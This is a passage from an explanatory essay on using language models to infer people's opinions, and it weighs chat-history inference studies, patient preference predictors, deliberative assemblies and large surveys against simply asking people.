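| Simulate groups with a language model | No individual guess to expose | Potentially high, and hard to detect without a survey | Easy, since anyone with the model can ask about other groups | Remains, and may become cheaper | Greatest, since nobody in the group need have answered |

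## Do people accept such inferences, and could they be asked instead?

Few people see what a system has inferred about them, so what they say about inference in general may not predict how they would react to an inference about themselves. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States what a language model could infer from their chat histories.

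### What ChatGPT users made of inferences about themselves

Participants uploaded their histories to a tool that picked out facts from their messages and drew inferences from them. For example, if a user had asked for help with a sick note and mentioned another fever, the tool might infer an ongoing health problem and pressure at work. Each participant rated about 12 inferences. They chose half themselves, and the other half were those the tool classed as most sensitive. In total, participants rated 215 inferences.

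The 18 participants were more often curious than upset. They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate and their comfort at 4 out of 5 on average. But 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference, and they felt much worse about an intrusive inference when it surprised them.

| How participants rated the inference | Inferences | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
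| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

Participants were uncomfortable with about two-thirds of the inferences they considered wrong, compared with 9% of those they considered accurate. One objected that the tool had inferred a habit from a single request. Some accurate inferences also made people uncomfortable, including one about legal records and gender identity, which a participant called a sensitive topic "in the current political climate".

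Participants were fairly comfortable with the chatbot's provider using an inference to improve later conversations (3.75 out of 5), but much less comfortable with advertisers using it (2.58) or outside tools acting on it (2.34). Several explained that they had chosen to deal only with the provider. They wanted to correct wrong inferences, restrict who could use accurate ones, and have the system forget inferences that mattered only for one task. Some also wanted to approve any transfer to another company.

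The tool sorted its inferences into six categories, including goals and relationships, but not political opinion. If people feel the same way about political inferences, Ana would mind less if the developer told her about them at the start and didn't share them with anyone else. A chatbot that worked out her politics from questions about recipes would be more likely to upset her. But the participants were mostly young, knew a lot about AI, and were willing to upload their chats to a researcher's tool. People who keep their politics secret would be less likely to volunteer.

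Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and 56% wanted the government to act on AI and privacy. Both figures are reasons not to assume that the public is as relaxed as these 18 people were, although neither is specifically about inference.

### Predicting what a silent patient would want

Doctors and philosophers have debated similar predictions for more than a decade. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stops. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

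Relatives are often wrong about which treatments a person would want. In studies that compared relatives' guesses with people's own answers about hypothetical treatments, the relatives were right 54–68% of the time (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022, *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*), compared with 50% for random guessing.

Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, considered whether a "patient preference predictor" could do better. Researchers would survey a large sample of the public on which treatments they would want in various situations, and work out how the answers vary with traits such as age, gender and religion. Doctors could then look up what people like S tend to choose. Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized version, a language model trained further on S's emails, posts and medical records, or on answers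 she gave while she was well.

The debate has produced several objections based on autonomy, a person's right to decide for themselves:

- **The original predictor treats S as a typical young woman.** The personalized version is meant to answer this by using what she herself wrote.
- **A machine can't appreciate her reasons.** Earp and colleagues reply that if her husband remembered her saying she would refuse tube feeding, nobody would ignore him because he didn't know why.
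- **She may care how others work out her wishes.** This objection comes from Mainz, who elsewhere defends people's freedom to infer what they like from information they obtained legitimately. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse the predictor in advance or choose which data it can use.

The privacy objection is that nobody should search S's private messages, even to help her. Earp and colleagues answer that she could have consented, and that the model could run on a local computer so that no outside company sees the messages. Relying on consent works less well for the patients who most need a prediction, because someone who never wrote instructions probably never consented to a predictor either. For these patients, Earp and colleagues list several options, including asking the family or using only public material, but don't choose between them.

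In *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Funer and Hempeler (2026) argue that patients who write instructions are making a decision, whereas a prediction only estimates what they would have decided. They consider this the most important objection to prediction, and better data wouldn't resolve it. They draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that written instructions are "performative, not merely evidentiary". Funer and Hempeler therefore rank a patient's stated wishes above any prediction, however accurate, and a prediction above other people's view of what is best for the patient. They would put more effort into digital tools that help people write instructions while they can.

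Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), who support the predictor, agree in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that up-to-date instructions would be ideal. But they reply that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write any, and that a review found no evidence that planning ahead makes care more likely to match patients' goals. They also report that, in early results, a predictor built by other researchers was right up to 70.6% of the time.

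In one experiment, language models imitated 1,052 people based on long interviews with them, and scored about 85% on a social survey. The score is the models' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time, for example, the models would have matched about 68% of answers. Because people don't always repeat their answers, someone's own answer is also an imperfect guide to what they will say next month.

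Most patients seem to like the idea of having their wishes predicted. In a survey of 1,169 hospital patients, 79% said they would want doctors and relatives to use a predictor if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15% said they wouldn't. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for someone else. Of these, 21 would support using a predictor if it made their guesses more accurate. The other five had decided based on what they thought was best for the patient, so a prediction of the patient's wishes wouldn't have helped them.

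But the relatives wanted to control how the predictor was used, even if the patient had wanted something different. Some feared that hospitals would use it to refuse expensive treatment, or that it would be biased against minorities. According to Earp and colleagues, German doctors were also hesitant, partly because they couldn't see how the software reached its answer.

### Most citizens can still answer

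The case for the predictor depends on S being unable to speak and on somebody having to decide about the tube now. Neither condition applies to Ana, because the developer could email her the statement about dementia this afternoon. Funer and Hempeler's ranking would have the developer ask before guessing. The 79% support among patients doesn't carry over to Ana either, because those patients were imagining a situation in which nobody could ask them.

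Some of the objections are also weaker in Ana's case, because a wrong guess about her changes one entry in a table of 500,000, whereas one about S could end S's life.

The developer can't ask some of the people the survey concerns. Someone with advanced dementia, for example, can't say whether people with dementia should be able to consent to assisted dying in advance. The developer has only their earlier statements, relatives' reports and perhaps a prediction, and the medical debate is directly relevant to how much weight each deserves.

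### Asking for longer

One way to ask people properly is to hold a deliberative assembly, in which a group of citizens, usually chosen by lottery, hear from experts, argue for several days and vote on recommendations. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara held a small one with 19 MIT undergraduates, described in *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies* (2025). Over three days the students drafted 29 recommendations on making the campus more sustainable, and 16 won the required 80% of the vote.

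The researchers recorded the discussions, so they could trace why people changed their minds. One student at first voted for MIT to sell its fossil fuel investments. By the last day, the proposal had a five-year deadline, experts had questioned whether it was feasible, and the student voted "neutral". A model given only the first vote would probably have predicted another "yes".

This is awkward for elicitation inference, because Konya and colleagues define what a person wants as their final, deliberate judgment. Twenty quick clicks may be enough to predict Ana's next click quite well, but not what she would think after three days with a hospice doctor.

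Assemblies only have time for a few issues, though. Spending half an hour on each of the 500 statements would take 250 hours, or more than 31 eight-hour days. And if 5% of the public have a serious disability, an assembly of 50 people drawn at random would include two or three of them on average, with an 8% chance of including none. Organizers can reserve places to make sure some are included, but two or three people would still have to represent everyone with a serious disability. Poole-Dayan and colleagues call assemblies "virtually impossible to scale up".

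### Asking more people

AI companies have mostly chosen to question many people briefly. For its 2023 exercise, Anthropic sought a sample that roughly matched American adults by age, gender, income and geography, according to its *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Later exercises reached other countries or many more people. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that users of the company's chatbot Claude talked to an AI interviewer in 70 languages in December 2025. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* puts the total at 80,508 people in seven days.

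| Exercise | Who took part | What each person did | Who was left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's vote on chatbot rules, 2023 | About 1,000 American adults | Voted on rules and could add their own | Everyone outside the United States |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked four chatbot answers to each of 5–20 prompts | People who can't read English |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | Had an open-ended conversation with an AI | People who don't use Claude |
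| Anthropic's American survey, 2025 | 51,993 people aged 16 and over | Filled in an online questionnaire | People without internet access |
| The MIT assembly | 19 students | Deliberated for three days | Everyone except a few students |

Leaving people who don't use AI out of a survey can change the result. In Anthropic's American survey, 70% of people who didn't use AI feared that it would displace jobs, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day. A company that listens only to its own customers will probably hear too little from people with doubts about AI.

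The size of the American survey also weakens the main argument for inference. Suppose the developer asked 52,000 people about assisted dying, again giving each person 20 statements. Each statement would get about 2,080 answers, with a margin of error of about 2 points. If 5% of participants had a serious disability, about 104 of them would judge each statement, compared with two or three in the original survey. The margin of error for that group would be about 10 points, whereas the best method Lequeu and colleagues tested was off by an average of 21.7 points for the worst-predicted group. The two figures measure different things, but asking looks better than inference for a group of this size.

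Asking people directly would cost more, but not prohibitively so. The collective dialogues that Konya and colleagues ran in 2023 cost about $10,000 for 1,500 people, so asking 52,000 people might cost around $350,000 if the price rose proportionally. A cheaper option would be to give all 50 disabled participants in the original survey the same 20 statements, chosen because they matter most to disabled people. The developer would then have 50 real answers from these participants to each of those statements, but none to the other 480.

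Asking more people doesn't help much with very small groups. If eight in every 1,000 participants depend on a ventilator, even the survey of 52,000 would get only about 17 answers per statement from them. The developer could look for more ventilator users through hospitals and patient organizations, or accept that it doesn't know what they think.

Companies also have to interpret the answers they get. OpenAI asked people about particular chatbot replies, then had researchers or a reasoning model turn the results into general rules. It didn't check the final proposals with participants and acknowledged that it might have misinterpreted their answers. The obvious remedy would have been to go back to participants for a vote, as Konya and colleagues did.

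### Letting people correct the guess

Some designs combine asking with inference. The simplest is opt-in inference, where the developer predicts answers only for people who agree to it. European law may require explicit consent anyway, but the developer could offer more than a single yes or no. Ana might allow predictions for group totals but not for tailoring the chatbot's replies to her, or she might refuse any that involve religion. The patient predictor's supporters would likewise let people choose which of their data it uses.

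A system could also show Ana her predicted answers and let her change them. Earp and colleagues discuss a medical version, in which a model drafts a patient's instructions for the patient to approve or edit. This makes the prediction more like a decision, which partly answers Funer and Hempeler's objection.

Checking the predictions would save Ana little time, because 480 of them at ten seconds each takes 80 minutes, the same as answering the questions. If she skims the list or never opens it, the developer has to decide how to treat the predictions she didn't correct. Counting them all as her opinions would make the correction step close to meaningless. It would be safer to show her a few predictions that could change the outcome and count only those she confirms.

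Seeing the prediction might also change a person's answer. Earp and colleagues report their critics' worry that families will find it hard to resist a predictor's apparently exact answer. This argument is about relatives and doctors and is not an experimental result, but it could apply at least as well to someone with no firm view. People often discover what they think while answering. In a survey described in *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making*, 85 of 119 people agreed that the methods used had helped them become aware of their preferences.

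Participants in the ChatGPT study rejected some of the inferences about them, so people don't accept everything a model tells them about themselves. But they rated each inference's accuracy after reading it, and a plausible description may have persuaded some of them. The 77% of inferences they rated as accurate could overstate how many were accurate.

The developer could measure this effect in its own survey by asking all 1,000 participants about advance consent, but first showing a randomly chosen half their predicted answer. Suppose the answers match the prediction 80% of the time in the group that didn't see it and 90% in the group that did. The second group would disagree with the prediction half as often, probably because some people went along with it. Without the comparison group, the developer might have reported that its model was 90% accurate.

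If seeing the prediction does sway people, Ana should answer first and see it afterwards. Her answer would then be a fair test of the model, and she would learn how well it predicts her opinions, which might affect whether she lets it predict the rest.

### Leaving a blank as a blank

The developer could also report only that two of the 50 disabled participants had judged a statement, without guessing what the others thought. This would avoid attributing opinions to people who hadn't expressed them, and readers could see how little the developer knew.

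A blank, however, can mean that Ana never saw the statement, that she saw it and skipped it, or that she has no opinion. The developer should offer "no view" as an answer and record the three cases separately, since only the unseen statements are a gap in the survey.

Ignoring the blanks isn't neutral either. For example, 30 of the 40 people who judged the statement about a 90-day waiting period were under 35. The developer can publish results for the two age groups separately without guessing about anyone, but the older group's result is based on only 10 people and has a margin of error of about 28 points.

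The developer could then ask another 60 of the older participants. At ten seconds each, that would take ten minutes in total, and if they split the same way, the margin would fall to about 11 points. Some wouldn't reply, and those who did might differ from those who didn't. But the developer would know who hadn't replied, and could say so when it published the result.
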